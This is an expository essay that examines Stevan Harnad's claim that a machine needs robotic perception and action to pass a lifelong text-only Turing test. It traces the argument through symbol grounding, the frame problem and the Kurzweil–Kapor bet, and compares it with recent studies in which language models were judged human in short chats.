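# Whether a machine needs a robot's senses and movement to pass a text-only Turing test

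## The verbal test, the robotic test and the claim that connects them

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing test in 1950 as a way of judging a machine by its conversation. A person exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to work out whether the partner is a human or a machine. If nobody can tell, the machine passes. Most people since have taken the test to be purely verbal.

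Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist who has written about the Turing test since the 1980s, thinks a machine could pass it in open-ended written conversation only if it could also perceive, handle and move among the things people talk about, as a robot might, even though no judge would ask it to. If he is right, a computer that has dealt only in text will eventually reveal that it is a machine. For decades, no machine conversed well enough to test this claim seriously. Language models, programs that learn to converse from enormous quantities of text, now make such a test possible.

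### Turing on bodies and language

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing began with a party game for three players. An interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman and asks questions to find out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He wanted the answers typed, ideally sent by teleprinter, so that the interrogator couldn't judge by tone of voice.

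Turing had another reason for keeping the players out of sight, which was to draw "a fairly sharp line" between a person's physical and intellectual capacities. He saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial skin, and he did not want to penalise it for its looks, just as he would not penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The witnesses may boast about their strength or charm, but the interrogator cannot demand a demonstration. Turing thought that questions and answers could still cover almost any field of human endeavour. His examples include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a chess problem, and an addition that the witness gets wrong after a thirty-second pause.

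Turing expected that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He offered these figures as a forecast, though later writers have often treated them as the pass mark. He guessed that about a billion binary digits of storage would be enough, "at any rate against a blind man". He supposed that the brain uses most of its storage for visual impressions. The remark about a blind man suggests that he thought sight might affect conversation in ways that a machine would need extra memory to imitate.

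Two years earlier, Turing had been more doubtful that a machine could learn languages without a body. In *Intelligent Machinery*, his 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory, he considered building an entire artificial man, with cameras, microphones and wheels. He thought this was probably the sure way to produce a thinking machine, but too slow and impractical. He preferred to see what a "brain" more or less without a body could do, and listed five fields for it: games such as chess, the learning of languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. He wrote that learning languages would be the most impressive of these, because it is the most human, but that it seemed to depend "rather too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible".

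By 1950 Turing was less doubtful. He proposed building a machine like a child's mind and educating it. The machine would have no legs and might have no eyes, but he told readers not to worry too much about this. Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, had shown that education can take place as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. Elsewhere in the paper, though, he wrote that a machine's inability to enjoy strawberries and cream may look frivolous but contributes to other inabilities, such as the difficulty of friendliness between human and machine. He closed with two suggestions for where to start. One was to teach the machine an abstract activity such as chess. The other was to give it the best sense organs money can buy and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which was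 right and thought people should try both.

Turing kept the interrogator from seeing the candidate's body, but he never settled whether a machine would need a body to produce the right words.

### Harnad's levels

In *The Annotation Game*, a passage-by-passage commentary on Turing's 1950 paper, Harnad (2008) agrees that a candidate's appearance should not count, but finds Turing's boundary between verbal and nonverbal performance arbitrary because people do more than talk. For example, a friend who is asked whether the moon is visible tonight can go and look, but a machine with only an email connection cannot.

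Harnad had been arguing for a wider test since *Minds, Machines and Searle* (Harnad, 1989). He called it the Total Turing Test. *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (Harnad, 1991) defines it as a test in which the candidate must do everything human beings can do with real objects and other people, well enough that nobody can tell it from a human. The labels T2, T3 and T4 appear in *Levels of Functional Equivalence in Reverse Bioengineering* (Harnad, 1994), and *Minds, Machines and Turing* (Harnad, 2001) gives the fullest account of the whole hierarchy of tests.

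In T2, the verbal test, the candidate receives and produces only words, and its performance must be indistinguishable from a person's. Harnad calls this the pen-pal version and sets a far higher standard than Turing's forecast would suggest. The candidate must be able to correspond for a lifetime with anyone who cares to write, without ever giving any of them grounds for suspicion. Harnad writes that fooling 70 per cent of people once is scientifically meaningless, because the test is supposed to establish a real capacity and a trick can work for an evening. This lifelong criterion requires stamina and breadth but not brilliance, since the candidate needs only the abilities that ordinary people share.

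T2 restricts how the machine communicates, but not what kind of machine it is. Turing limited his game to digital computers, but Harnad drops that limit and admits any machine built by people, including one with sensors or analogue parts. A robot could therefore take the verbal test without its pen pals knowing it was a robot.

T3 is the robotic test. The candidate must be indistinguishable from a person both in conversation and in perceiving and acting in the world, again for a lifetime. T3 includes T2, since talking is something people do. Looks still do not count, so a robot with a metal face could pass. A simulated robot does not qualify, just as a simulated aeroplane does not fly. If engineers build a virtual robot in a virtual world and let people question it by email, Harnad regards that as an instance of T2. He places two levels above T3. T4 adds indistinguishable internal workings,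 such as those a neuroscientist would study, and T5 extends the match to the last molecule. The only things below T2 are what he calls toys, models that reproduce some fragment of human ability, such as playing chess.

### The grounding problem

Harnad's case for tying T2 to T3 grew out of a puzzle about how words get connected to things. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad asks readers to imagine learning Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary, where looking up a word leads only to more Chinese characters. Learning Chinese as a second language this way would be very hard but perhaps not hopeless. People who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar, Harnad points out, because they already have a first language and a lifetime of experience to draw on. He thinks it would be impossible to learn Chinese as a first language from the dictionary alone, and that this is the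 task facing a computer whose only materials are symbols.

He uses "symbol system" to mean a set of arbitrary tokens that a machine combines and recombines by explicit rules. The rules depend only on the tokens' shapes, and people can consistently interpret the whole system as being about something. The people supply that interpretation, just as the words in a book are about horses only because readers know what horses are. Grounding is whatever, besides other words, connects a word to the things it is about.

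Harnad also sketched how a system might acquire it. The system first needs to tell things apart, which it could do by comparing internal copies of the patterns that objects cast on its senses. It then needs to identify them, and it can't use the raw copies for this because there are too many and they blend into one another. It has to classify a horse seen from the front as a horse without also classifying a mule as one. So it must learn to filter the sensory pattern down to the features that reliably separate members of a category from similar things. The names of categories learned this way become its elementary words, which it can use to learn new categories from descriptions. A learner who can already pick out horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the phrase "a horse with stripes". Learning "horse" by perceiving and handling horses is direct grounding, and learning "zebra"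 from the phrase is indirect grounding. Harnad argued in 1994 that a system that could pass T3 would count as grounded on this account, because its own dealings with objects connect its words to them without an outside interpreter.

Language models raise the puzzle again in a new form because of how engineers make them. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network takes a stretch of them and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure compares this forecast with the actual next token and adjusts the numbers slightly to make that token more probable. After trillions of tokens from books, web pages, computer code and other sources, the network becomes good at continuing almost any text, which takes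 some command of grammar, fact, style and the drift of an argument. Engineers then turn it into a conversational partner by training it on sample dialogues and rewarding it for replies that human raters or automatic checks score highly. To answer a question, the finished model produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and repeats. A text-only model receives only text, in both training and use. A multimodal model also learns from images, sound or other sensory data, which engineers convert into numbers that the same network can process.

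A text-only model looks rather like Harnad's dictionary learner, because only words ever reach it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) retells the dictionary example when it asks whether such models understand what they read and write, and describes the field as deeply divided on the answer. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats the problem for models trained only on text as analogous to the one Harnad first posed for classical symbol systems. In 1990, Harnad did not count neural networks as symbol systems, and thought them a natural candidate for linking names to sensory features. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), he says that ChatGPT, OpenAI's conversational language model, lacks direct sensorimotor grounding. He is also surprised by how much it can do without that grounding, and looks for the explanation in constraints within language itself that show up only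 at very large scale.

### The necessity claim and its neighbours

The necessity claim is that only a system with the capacities T3 tests could pass T2 under the lifelong criterion. In 1991 Harnad wrote that there were "strong reasons to doubt" that a machine could pass T2 unless it could also pass T3. Ten years later he stated the claim flatly, as something that follows if linguistic capacity must rest on robotic capacity. His reasons concern how much people draw on their dealings with real things in open-ended conversation.

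Harnad claims that a candidate without robotic abilities would lack what it takes to produce the words, not that T2 examines those abilities. He presents this as an empirical hypothesis that may be wrong, not as a truth of logic. A single system that could sustain T2 for a lifetime but could not perceive and act as people do would refute it. Five minutes of successful imitation would not be enough. A text-only model's failure would not by itself confirm the hypothesis, since the model may have failed for an unrelated reason, such as a poor memory for what its correspondent wrote last year.

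In the 1991 version, Harnad wrote that the robotic capacities might be "only latent", meaning that the candidate has them but never shows them in the test. That is reasonable for a robot that is answering letters, but it makes counterexamples harder to recognise. If a computer with no sensors or limbs could also have latent capacities, because it would see and walk properly once somebody attached them, then a text-only system that seemed to refute the claim might satisfy it.

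People often confuse the necessity claim with the Chinese Room, a much better-known argument about understanding. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle supposed that a computer program could pass the verbal test in Chinese, then imagined carrying out the program by hand while knowing no Chinese. He looks up the shapes of incoming characters in a rule book and sends out the characters the rules specify. His correspondents take him for a Chinese speaker, but he understands none of the exchange. Since the program is the same whoever or whatever runs it, Searle concluded that no computer understands Chinese merely by running it. Defenders of artificial intelligence replied that the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the rule book. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, and the whole system would then be inside his head. Harnad finds the argument persuasive but does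 not call it a proof, because it remains logically possible that following the rules creates a second mind alongside Searle's.

Searle supposes that a program passes T2 and argues that it still would not understand. The necessity claim is that a system without robotic capacities could not pass T2. A person can accept either claim and reject the other. Harnad accepts both. He has said that if a purely computational system did pass T2, his grounding hypothesis would be false, but he would still deny that the system had a mind, for Searle's reasons.

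He also holds that T3 is the better test of whether a machine has a mind. People can't observe one another's minds directly, so they judge by behaviour, and T3 covers all of that behaviour while T2 covers only words. Harnad argues that Searle's manoeuvre does not work against T3, because to stand in for a machine that sees, Searle would have to do the work of its light sensors as well as follow its rules, and then he would be seeing. Harnad concedes, however, that a robot could pass T3 without having a mind.

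The philosopher Larry Hauser objected in 1993 that these positions are inconsistent. If only a system with robotic capacities can pass T2, then passing T2 already shows that the system has them, and it is hard to see why T3 should be better evidence of intelligence. Harnad replied that there is no contradiction, because the necessity claim might turn out to be false, and that judges have more to go on with a robot than with a pen pal and can catch it out more easily. This reply resolves the inconsistency but leaves part of Hauser's objection standing. If the necessity claim is true, a lifelong pass at T2 would be evidence of everything T3 tests, and the advantage of T3 would be mainly practical. If it is false, a machine could write convincing letters for a lifetime and still be unable to find a cup on a table.

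## The argument from open-ended conversation, premise by premise

Harnad made his case for the necessity claim piecemeal, in papers that are mostly about something else, such as Searle's Chinese Room or the wording of Turing's article. He never numbered the steps. His papers of 1989, 1994, 2001 and 2008 together supply an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. To pass T2, a machine must be able to correspond with anyone, for a lifetime, without giving itself away.
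2. Over a lifetime, letters can turn to anything that people perceive or do.
3. People do not talk about such things with a separate language module. Their talk draws on the abilities they use to perceive and handle things.
4. Nobody can prepare a stock of symbols, with rules for combining them, that will cover everything the letters might bring up.
5. Therefore only a system with the capacities that T3 tests could pass T2.

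Premises 1 and 2 describe the task and are fairly safe. Premise 1 is the lifelong criterion, which Harnad stipulates, so someone who prefers a five-minute test is talking about a different test. If a correspondence may last for decades, premise 2 requires little support beyond the fact that people write to one another about their kitchens, bad knees and holidays.

The difficulty is getting from there to 5. Premise 3 is about how people manage to talk about the world. Premise 4 is that one alternative, using symbols and rules that engineers prepare beforehand, will not work. The conclusion follows only if there are no other ways. Even then, the premises would establish only that the machine needs some contact with the world besides symbols, which is weaker than 5. To pass T3, a machine must do everything people can do with their senses and limbs. A computer with a camera has some contact with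 the world, but it would fail T3 because it cannot, for example, make a bed.

### Photographs, news and practical details

In his 2008 commentary on Turing, Harnad gives three examples of how a pen pal without senses might give itself away. It might have nothing to say about the family photographs its correspondent keeps enclosing, know nothing of current events, or falter under close questioning about what things feel like and how people do things.

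Harnad has used the example of the photograph longest. In *Does Mind Piggyback on Robotic and Symbolic Capacity?* (1994), he imagines a lifelong correspondence with someone you take for an ageing playboy in Melbourne, who turns out to be a machine in Los Alamos. If you had enclosed pictures of yourself growing older over the years, and your friend could never say anything about them, you would become suspicious. In the 2001 paper, Harnad replaces these pictures with a photo of a blue object, or the object itself, sent with a request for an opinion of it. A computer without sensors can do nothing with either.

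The obvious reply is that T2 excludes photographs, since it allows only words in and words out, a rule Harnad himself sets in the 2001 paper. With a text-only channel, a human pen pal could not comment on the picture either, and a fair comparison gives both candidates the same channel. If the channel also carries pictures, the judges are testing sight, which is part of T3, and a machine without eyes would be expected to fail.

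Harnad expected some such reply. In 1994 he asked readers to resist the urge to think of a trick for getting around the enclosure, because the candidate must handle every situation that people can handle with their senses and limbs. But that is the requirement for T3, so applying it to a T2 candidate assumes the conclusion. In 2001 Harnad noted that a computer with sensors attached would no longer be just a computer, then wrote "Never mind" and went on to discuss Searle's hypothetical program as a legitimate T2 passer. The enclosure is a good argument against Turing's rule that only digital computers may compete, but it gives no reason to expect that a system without senses would make mistakes in text. A candidate also doesn't need T3 capacity to cope with the enclosure, since a multimodal model can comment on the blue object without being able to pick it up.

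The example about news is weaker still. Harnad asks whether the pen pal would give itself away if it were totally ignorant of contemporary events, "apart from those we describe in our letters". Harnad concedes most of the point by making this exception, because a machine that can learn about events from letters can also learn about them from newspapers. People learn most of what they know about distant events by reading or hearing about them. A machine that knows nothing after a certain date needs newer text rather than eyes.

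Some of what a pen pal would know never reaches a newspaper, such as the noise the neighbours made last night or whether it is raining on the garden. A machine posing as a resident of Melbourne could look up the weather, but it would have to invent the neighbours and avoid contradicting itself for forty years. That would be hard in the way that writing a long series of novels is hard, because it requires memory and consistency more than hearing.

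Of the three examples, only close questioning about sensory and practical detail bears directly on the necessity claim, because a person can answer such questions in words, entirely within the rules. A correspondent might ask how your grip changes when a wet glass starts to slip, or how you would get a mattress round the bend in a narrow staircase with one other person. Harnad asks whether anyone could second-guess all of that "purely verbally in advance", and he clearly expects the answer to be no. He offers no evidence for this. How much of this knowledge people have written down, and how much a system could work out from what they have written, are empirical matters, and researchers have since put questions like the ones about the glass and the mattress to language models.

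### Language as a module

Premise 3 comes from Harnad's 1989 paper on Searle. Harnad objected that there was no reason to think a rule book like the one in the Chinese Room would pass the verbal test. The judge may ask about anything one could discuss with a person, including the candidate's past, hopes and fears. Harnad asked where the ability to understand Chinese stops and the rest of a person's mental competence begins. He thought Searle and his opponents in artificial intelligence shared the untested assumption that somebody could build a self-contained language module that would pass the verbal test without being able to do everything else people do.

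Harnad had two positive reasons for thinking the assumption false. One, which he calls the convergence argument, is that fewer designs work as a model takes on more of the mind's abilities. There may be many arbitrary ways to imitate a small part of what the mind does, such as playing a simple game, but most of them rely on tricks that work for nothing else. A model with more abilities needs general principles that serve all of them at once. Harnad concluded that a model able to converse about everything would probably have had to solve the problems of perception and action along the way.

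Harnad's other reason is evolutionary. He pointed out in 1991 that many species can perceive and act without language, but he knew of none that has language and lacks those abilities. He also found it hard to imagine a machine chatting coherently about objects "till doomsday" if it knew about them only from hearsay.

The evolutionary evidence is weaker than it looks. Every animal has to find food and avoid predators, so natural selection has never acted on one that only reads and writes. The order in which abilities evolved shows what human language developed from, but it is little evidence of what an engineer could build. For example, airliners fly without flapping their wings, even though every animal that flies under its own power flaps its wings.

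When Harnad (1986) was trying out these ideas on a computer network, in *Searle, Turing, Symbols, Categories*, Michael Maxwell of Boeing replied that October with what he thought was good evidence against them. His group had a program that could analyse the grammar of a large part of English without any information about meaning. It could handle Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem *Jabberwocky* as easily as one of Harnad's articles. Maxwell added that brain damage often impairs one area of language and spares others. These are reasons to think that language has separable parts, but premise 3 denies that the whole ability to converse is separable from perception and action. A program that cannot tell that *Jabberwocky* is nonsense could not keep up a correspondence for long. Studies of the brain, and of people who lack a sense or cannot move, bear on the premise more directly.

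### The frame problem

Premise 4 is uncontroversial if it means that nobody can write out in advance a reply to every possible letter. Even if a writer had only ten sensible choices for each word, a hundred-word letter could take 10<sup>100</sup> forms, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Harnad made the same point about chess in 1989, arguing that the rules fix every possible move, but neither brains nor computers can store them all, and that finding a shortcut is the whole problem.

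No serious program works from such a list, however. Programs have rules, which can generate replies that nobody wrote down. Premise 4 therefore supports the conclusion only if it means that symbols and rules together will also fall short. Harnad argued for this in 1994 by appealing again to the photograph and then to the learner with only a Chinese dictionary. The dictionary example may show that the learner would never understand Chinese, but it does not show that the learner's letters would look wrong to someone who did. Harnad even said that the machine's letter would make sense to its reader, and that the sense would be in the reader's mind. That is a reason to deny that the machine understands, but it leaves open whether the machine would pass the test.

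The frame problem comes closer to supporting premise 4, because it concerns mistakes that other people can see. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described it in 1969, when programs stored their knowledge as sentences in a logical language and derived further sentences by rule. Suppose such a program knows that a red box is on a table and that somebody then moves the box to the floor. It has a rule that moving a thing changes its location. But it also needs to know that the box is still red, that the table has not moved and that the lights are still on, and it cannot derive any of this unless its designers add statements that say so. With a hundred kinds of action and a thousand facts, they might need up to a hundred thousand statements about what does not change. Logicians later found compact ways to say that things stay as they are unless something changes them, but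 a program with this rule must still work out what a particular event changes.

Harnad (1993), in *Problems, Problems*, defines the frame problem more broadly, as arising whenever a system that seemed to understand a situation does something that contradicts that impression. His example is a program that appears to know a good deal about a room but then behaves as if everything in the room ceases to exist when one leaves, a case nobody had previously tested. People also have gaps in their knowledge, but one more fact usually fills the gap, and the rest of what they know remains coherent. The program's lapse suggests that it never had the knowledge its users credited it with. It had handled only a small amount of data, which would have fit many interpretations, and its users had chosen a flattering one.

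If Harnad is right, a purely verbal candidate should eventually make a mistake of this kind when writing to a pen pal. It might write sensibly about its kitchen for years and then mention a cup that stayed in mid-air after the table collapsed. In 2008, Harnad wrote that nobody can foresee every move a robot will have to make in the real world, and that the text-only test, T2, has the same problem.

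Harnad also describes the optimist's answer fairly. Engineers could keep adding sentences until the candidate made only mistakes that people also make, which nobody would take as a sign that something was wrong. That would meet T2's standard, which allows errors as long as they are the kind a person would make. Harnad replies that he is more pessimistic, and that he does not think symbols alone can frame knowledge, however encyclopedic they are. He gives no proof that the lapses would keep coming. His pessimism was reasonable in 1993, when adding sentences meant paying people to write them one at a time, but it was a prediction about a scale nobody had tried.

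Harnad (1995), in *Grounding Symbolic Capacity in Robotic Capacity*, explains that a robot would be better off because its designers don't have to predict the world in symbols. The world acts on the robot directly, so it can look to check whether a cup is still on the table. This helps a robot working in a kitchen, but it less obviously helps one writing letters, since correspondents mostly write about things that are not in front of them. A person describing a childhood bedroom, for example, can't go back and check it. The person must rely on something left by earlier contact with rooms, and the frame problem does not show that only such contact could supply it.

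The 1995 paper extends the objection to neural networks, which include language models. Harnad writes that if the target is only T2, a network faces the same objections as a conventional program, because a conventional program can simulate it. Those objections, Searle's argument and the grounding problem, are about whether the words mean anything to the machine, and they don't imply that a network would make a blunder that ends a correspondence.

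### From people to machines

Even if premise 3 is true, and people can talk about the world only because they can perceive and handle it, that is a fact about people. Multiple realisability is the idea that different mechanisms can produce the same ability, as a spring, a pendulum and a quartz crystal can all keep time. If conversation is multiply realisable, a machine may converse by means that no person uses.

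Harnad accepts the general idea and has relied on it. In the 1986 discussion, he cited multiple realisability against people who would insist that a thinking machine must work like a brain. Three years later he wrote that there may be radically different ways to build the equivalent of a human brain, some without any biochemistry. The 2001 paper describes nine imaginary candidates, all indistinguishable from people in what they say and do. Three have inner workings quite unlike a brain's, and Harnad thinks it would be wrong to deprive any of the nine of their civil rights.

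So Harnad accepts any mechanism, as long as the performance meets the test. That is a consistent position for T3, where seeing and handling things are part of the performance. In T2 the performance is only words, and everything behind them, including any ability to see or handle things, is part of the mechanism. His openness about mechanisms ought to cover that ability too, so he needs a special reason for saying that this part of the human mechanism has no substitute.

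The inference can fail because an ability can depend on others in people but not in a machine, as chess shows. In 1991 Harnad thought it unlikely that people's ability to play chess is a module independent of their abilities to see, move, manipulate and reason. He may well be right about people, but in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

Harnad would answer that chess is a toy task, a fragment of human ability that many designs can handle, and that the convergence argument applies to the whole range of human ability. Conversation is much closer to that whole range than chess is. But the argument implies only that fewer designs work as the task grows, not that only one will work or that every design that works has eyes and hands.

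The special reason would have to come from premise 4, on which Harnad has made two important concessions. In 1989 he wrote that if all of a machine's inputs and outputs were symbols, there would be no reason why everything in between could not be symbols too. In 2008 he accepted that a computer could in principle simulate a robot that passes T3, together with a virtual world for it to live in, and that the simulation could describe what the robot would do in every situation. That includes what the robot would write, so a computer running the simulation could send the robot's letters.

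Harnad's comparison with the simulated aeroplane works for T3, because a simulated robot can't fetch anyone a real cup of tea, but it doesn't work for letters, because a simulated letter that reaches the correspondent is a real letter. So if premise 4 means that symbols and rules could not produce a lifetime of convincing letters even in principle, it conflicts with what Harnad grants elsewhere.

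Premise 4 could still be true in practice. Engineers would have to know how to build the robot before they could simulate it, and they would also have to simulate enough of its surroundings. Harnad points out that roboticists had got less out of virtual worlds than one might have expected, and had found it better to use the real world as its own model. On this reading, the necessity claim is that no feasible route to lifelong conversation avoids sensorimotor capacity. This claim is substantial, and it could turn out to be false if somebody found an easier route.

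### How the claim changed between 1986 and 2008

Harnad first put the argument to a wide audience on 27 September 1986, in a posting to Usenet, a network of discussion groups that predates the web. He had been giving talks on the material for a year and was about to publish it, and he invited criticism on the off chance that there was an objection he had not rebutted. He wrote that symbol manipulation alone could pass the verbal test "in principle (though not necessarily in practice)", but that the robotic test necessarily requires something more, because a light sensor has to respond to light. Whether the verbal test also required something more depended on whether language was a module, and Harnad said only that it might not be.

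Frank Adams, who worked at a software company, replied that connecting symbols to physical signals was essentially a solved problem, as digital audio recording showed, and that robots failed mostly because their symbolic part was inadequate. He therefore expected that anyone with a program able to pass the verbal test could extend it to the robotic test with comparatively little extra work, though this might still take some years. If Adams was right, a system that passed T2 would be most of the way to T3, much as the necessity claim says, but the dependence would run in the other direction, since the machine's skill with objects would depend on its first becoming good with words.

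The 1989 paper repeats the sentence about principle and practice almost unchanged. In it, Harnad calls the independence of language "an open question" and says he thinks it unlikely. He also asks for less than full T3, suggesting that to get a model to converse at all, its designers may need something like the central machinery of a robot with its eyes and limbs disconnected. If a program on an ordinary computer did pass, he would be torn between his doubts about computers and his confidence in the test, and he preferred to wait and see whether it happened.

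By 1991, Harnad had moved from treating the question as open to seeing "strong reasons to doubt". In the same paper, he still says that linguistic communication could in principle be mindless symbol manipulation. These views don't contradict each other, since something can be logically possible but unlikely to work.

Hauser (1993) attacked this paper in *Reaping the Whirlwind*. He calls the necessity claim Harnad's Conjecture and takes it to mean that the sensorimotor capacities T3 tests are causally necessary for the linguistic capacities T2 tests. He objects that T3 would add nothing if the conjecture were true, and would be a bad test of linguistic capacity if it were false, because a machine with perfect command of language could fail T3 for lack of hands. Hauser notes that René Descartes had been in a similar position in 1637. Descartes proposed one test of language and another of action,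 thought that both depended on reason, and in practice relied mostly on the language test.

The dilemma is sound, but it is an objection only to Harnad's proposal to replace T2 with T3. Hauser does not argue that the conjecture is false, and one half of his dilemma assumes it is true. Someone who believes the conjecture can accept the dilemma and conclude that T2 is a better test than Harnad thought.

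Hauser also suspected that Harnad had a reply in mind if a machine without sensorimotor capacities did pass T2. Harnad could say that the machine produced the right words without understanding them, and that T3 was meant to test for understanding. Hauser observed that the case for T3 would then depend entirely on Searle's Chinese Room, which he did not accept. He also addressed the phrase about principle and practice, arguing that the bare logical possibility of mindless symbol manipulation passing T2 does not discredit T2 as an empirical test. Somebody would have to show that it could happen in fact.

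In his 2001 reply, Harnad answers the first half of the dilemma with a point about engineering. If verbal capacity depends on robotic capacity, anyone who wants to build a machine that passes T2 will have to build the robotic capacity first, whether or not the judges ever test it, so T3 is the better target. This seems right, and it gives T3 a use that Hauser's dilemma does not affect. But the argument assumes that verbal capacity depends on robotic capacity, so it can't be a reason to believe that it does.

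Harnad worded the claim most confidently in 1994, between Hauser's paper and that reply, when he wrote that there were "good reasons to believe that a pure symbol system could never pass T2". The reasons he gave were the photograph and the dictionary.

In 2001 Harnad said that either no program alone could ever pass the lifelong test, or any program that did pass would still have no mind. He was arguing against computationalism, the view that thinking is a kind of computation, and either possibility would count against it. But only the first concerns what it takes to converse. It is also narrower than the claim that a machine needs a robot's senses and movement, because it rules out only programs alone and would allow a computer with a camera and a microphone.

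In the 2008 commentary, Harnad returns to the stronger line and calls the impossibility of foreseeing every contingency a "latent (and I think fatal) flaw in T2 itself". This is an odd description, because if close questions about wet glasses and narrow staircases would expose a pen pal with no senses, then T2 is good at catching such candidates, as a test should be. The flaw would lie in the hope that a computer alone could pass. Harnad also thinks that a digital computer alone is unlikely to answer such questions well, let alone indistinguishably from a person, "regardless of how rich a data-base it is given in advance".

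## What it takes to pass, and what language models have passed

Language models have taken many Turing tests with human judges, and several have passed. How much this counts against the claim that a machine needs a robot's senses and movement to pass depends on how long the judges had, what they asked, and whether the model that passed had been trained on anything besides text.

### Five minutes, two hours and a lifetime

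Turing's forecast gives the loosest standard, since the machine needs to fool only about three in ten interrogators for five minutes. Experimenters today often keep the five-minute limit but use a stricter standard. Each interrogator questions a machine and a person side by side, and the machine passes if interrogators tell the two apart no better than chance.

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet on a much longer version of the test. Kurzweil says that a computer will pass by the end of 2029, and Kapor says that none will. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the stake at $20,000, which goes to a charity of the winner's choice.

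Under the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), three judges each interview four candidates by instant message for two hours apiece, or twenty-four hours in all. One candidate is a computer and the others are people the judges do not know. All four may invent their life histories. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. Each judge also ranks the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat those of at least two of the three people. Even a perfect imitation would satisfy this ranking rule in only about 56 per cent of trials if the judges ranked at random.

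Kapor bet against the computer largely because computers have no bodies. In *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), he argues that people know how things look, sound, smell, taste and feel, and that a smart judge could expose a computer by asking about such experience. Kurzweil expected computers to get their knowledge from scanned books. Kapor replied that people learn mainly by experience, and that most of their knowledge of physical, perceptual and emotional matters is tacit. Because they cannot fully put it into words and have never written it down, he argued, a computer could not get it even by reading a whole library.

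This is more specific than Harnad's remark that nobody could second-guess such questions in advance, but it is incomplete. The judge sees only words, and the human candidates can't express this knowledge either, so lacking it won't directly give the computer away. The lack has to show up in questions that people answer easily without being able to explain how, such as whether a sofa will fit through a door. Kapor assumed that a computer could not learn to give the same answers from text. In 2002 nobody had trained a program on enough text to find out.

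Kurzweil, in *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, called this Kapor's most compelling argument and agreed that most experience is not book learning. He answered that AIs with bodies would learn by dealing with people directly, and could also watch people interacting on the web. He conceded that a machine would also have to defend a fictional history, which is harder than defending a real one even for humans. Kurzweil never bet that a computer could pass without a body. The rules let any nonbiological machine compete, including a robot, and a robot could win him the bet without showing that a body is unnecessary.

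The bet has three years left. In 2014, when the promoters of the chatbot Eugene Goostman announced that it had passed a Turing test, Kurzweil posted a transcript of his own conversation with it and did not claim victory. He expected a long period of dubious announcements. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict the outcome, and 525 forecasters have given Kurzweil's side an 85 per cent chance.

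Harnad's lifelong criterion is far stricter than either of these, and under it even the machine's oldest friend may be the judge.

### Jones and Bergen's three-party test

The best-known experiments use the coin-toss standard. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported two studies with five-minute conversations, and *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added a third with fifteen-minute conversations.

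The participants in the five-minute studies were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight games, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator exchanged messages of up to 300 characters with a person and a machine on a split screen, then said which was human, how confident they were and why. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

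The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that interrogators could catch a weak opponent. Each language model was given a prompt, a written instruction to read before the conversation. The basic prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. The persona prompt also told it to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Both prompts supplied information that human participants would have, such as the game's instructions and recent news. For the weather, Jones and Bergen told the model to make an educated guess. They had chosen the persona and the two leading models as the strongest of the five prompts and seven models they tried.

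The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
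| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

GPT-4.5 and LLaMa passed with the persona. With the basic prompt, they were at chance among the Prolific volunteers but clearly below it among the undergraduates. Even without the persona, both models met Turing's less demanding forecast overall by fooling more than three in ten interrogators, but GPT-4o and ELIZA did not.

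Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73 per cent of games, so consistently that they must have been telling it apart from the person and attaching the wrong labels. Someone who knew the figure could have won 73 per cent of the games by choosing whichever witness seemed less human. Jones and Bergen accept that this might count as failing a test of indistinguishability, but reply that real people also vary in how human they seem to a stranger. That reply is fair for a five-minute chat but less convincing for a lifelong correspondence, in which a friend has years to learn what the machine's letters are like.

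LLaMa-3.1-405B is the most informative candidate for testing the necessity claim because Meta released it, in 2024, as a text-only model, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 all accept images. With the basic prompt, LLaMa did about as well as GPT-4.5 and much better than GPT-4o, so the results give no sign that images helped. The comparison isn't clean, because the models also differ in size, age and manner. Even so, a model that had received only text did about as well as people in a fifteen-minute test, which is longer than Turing asked for.

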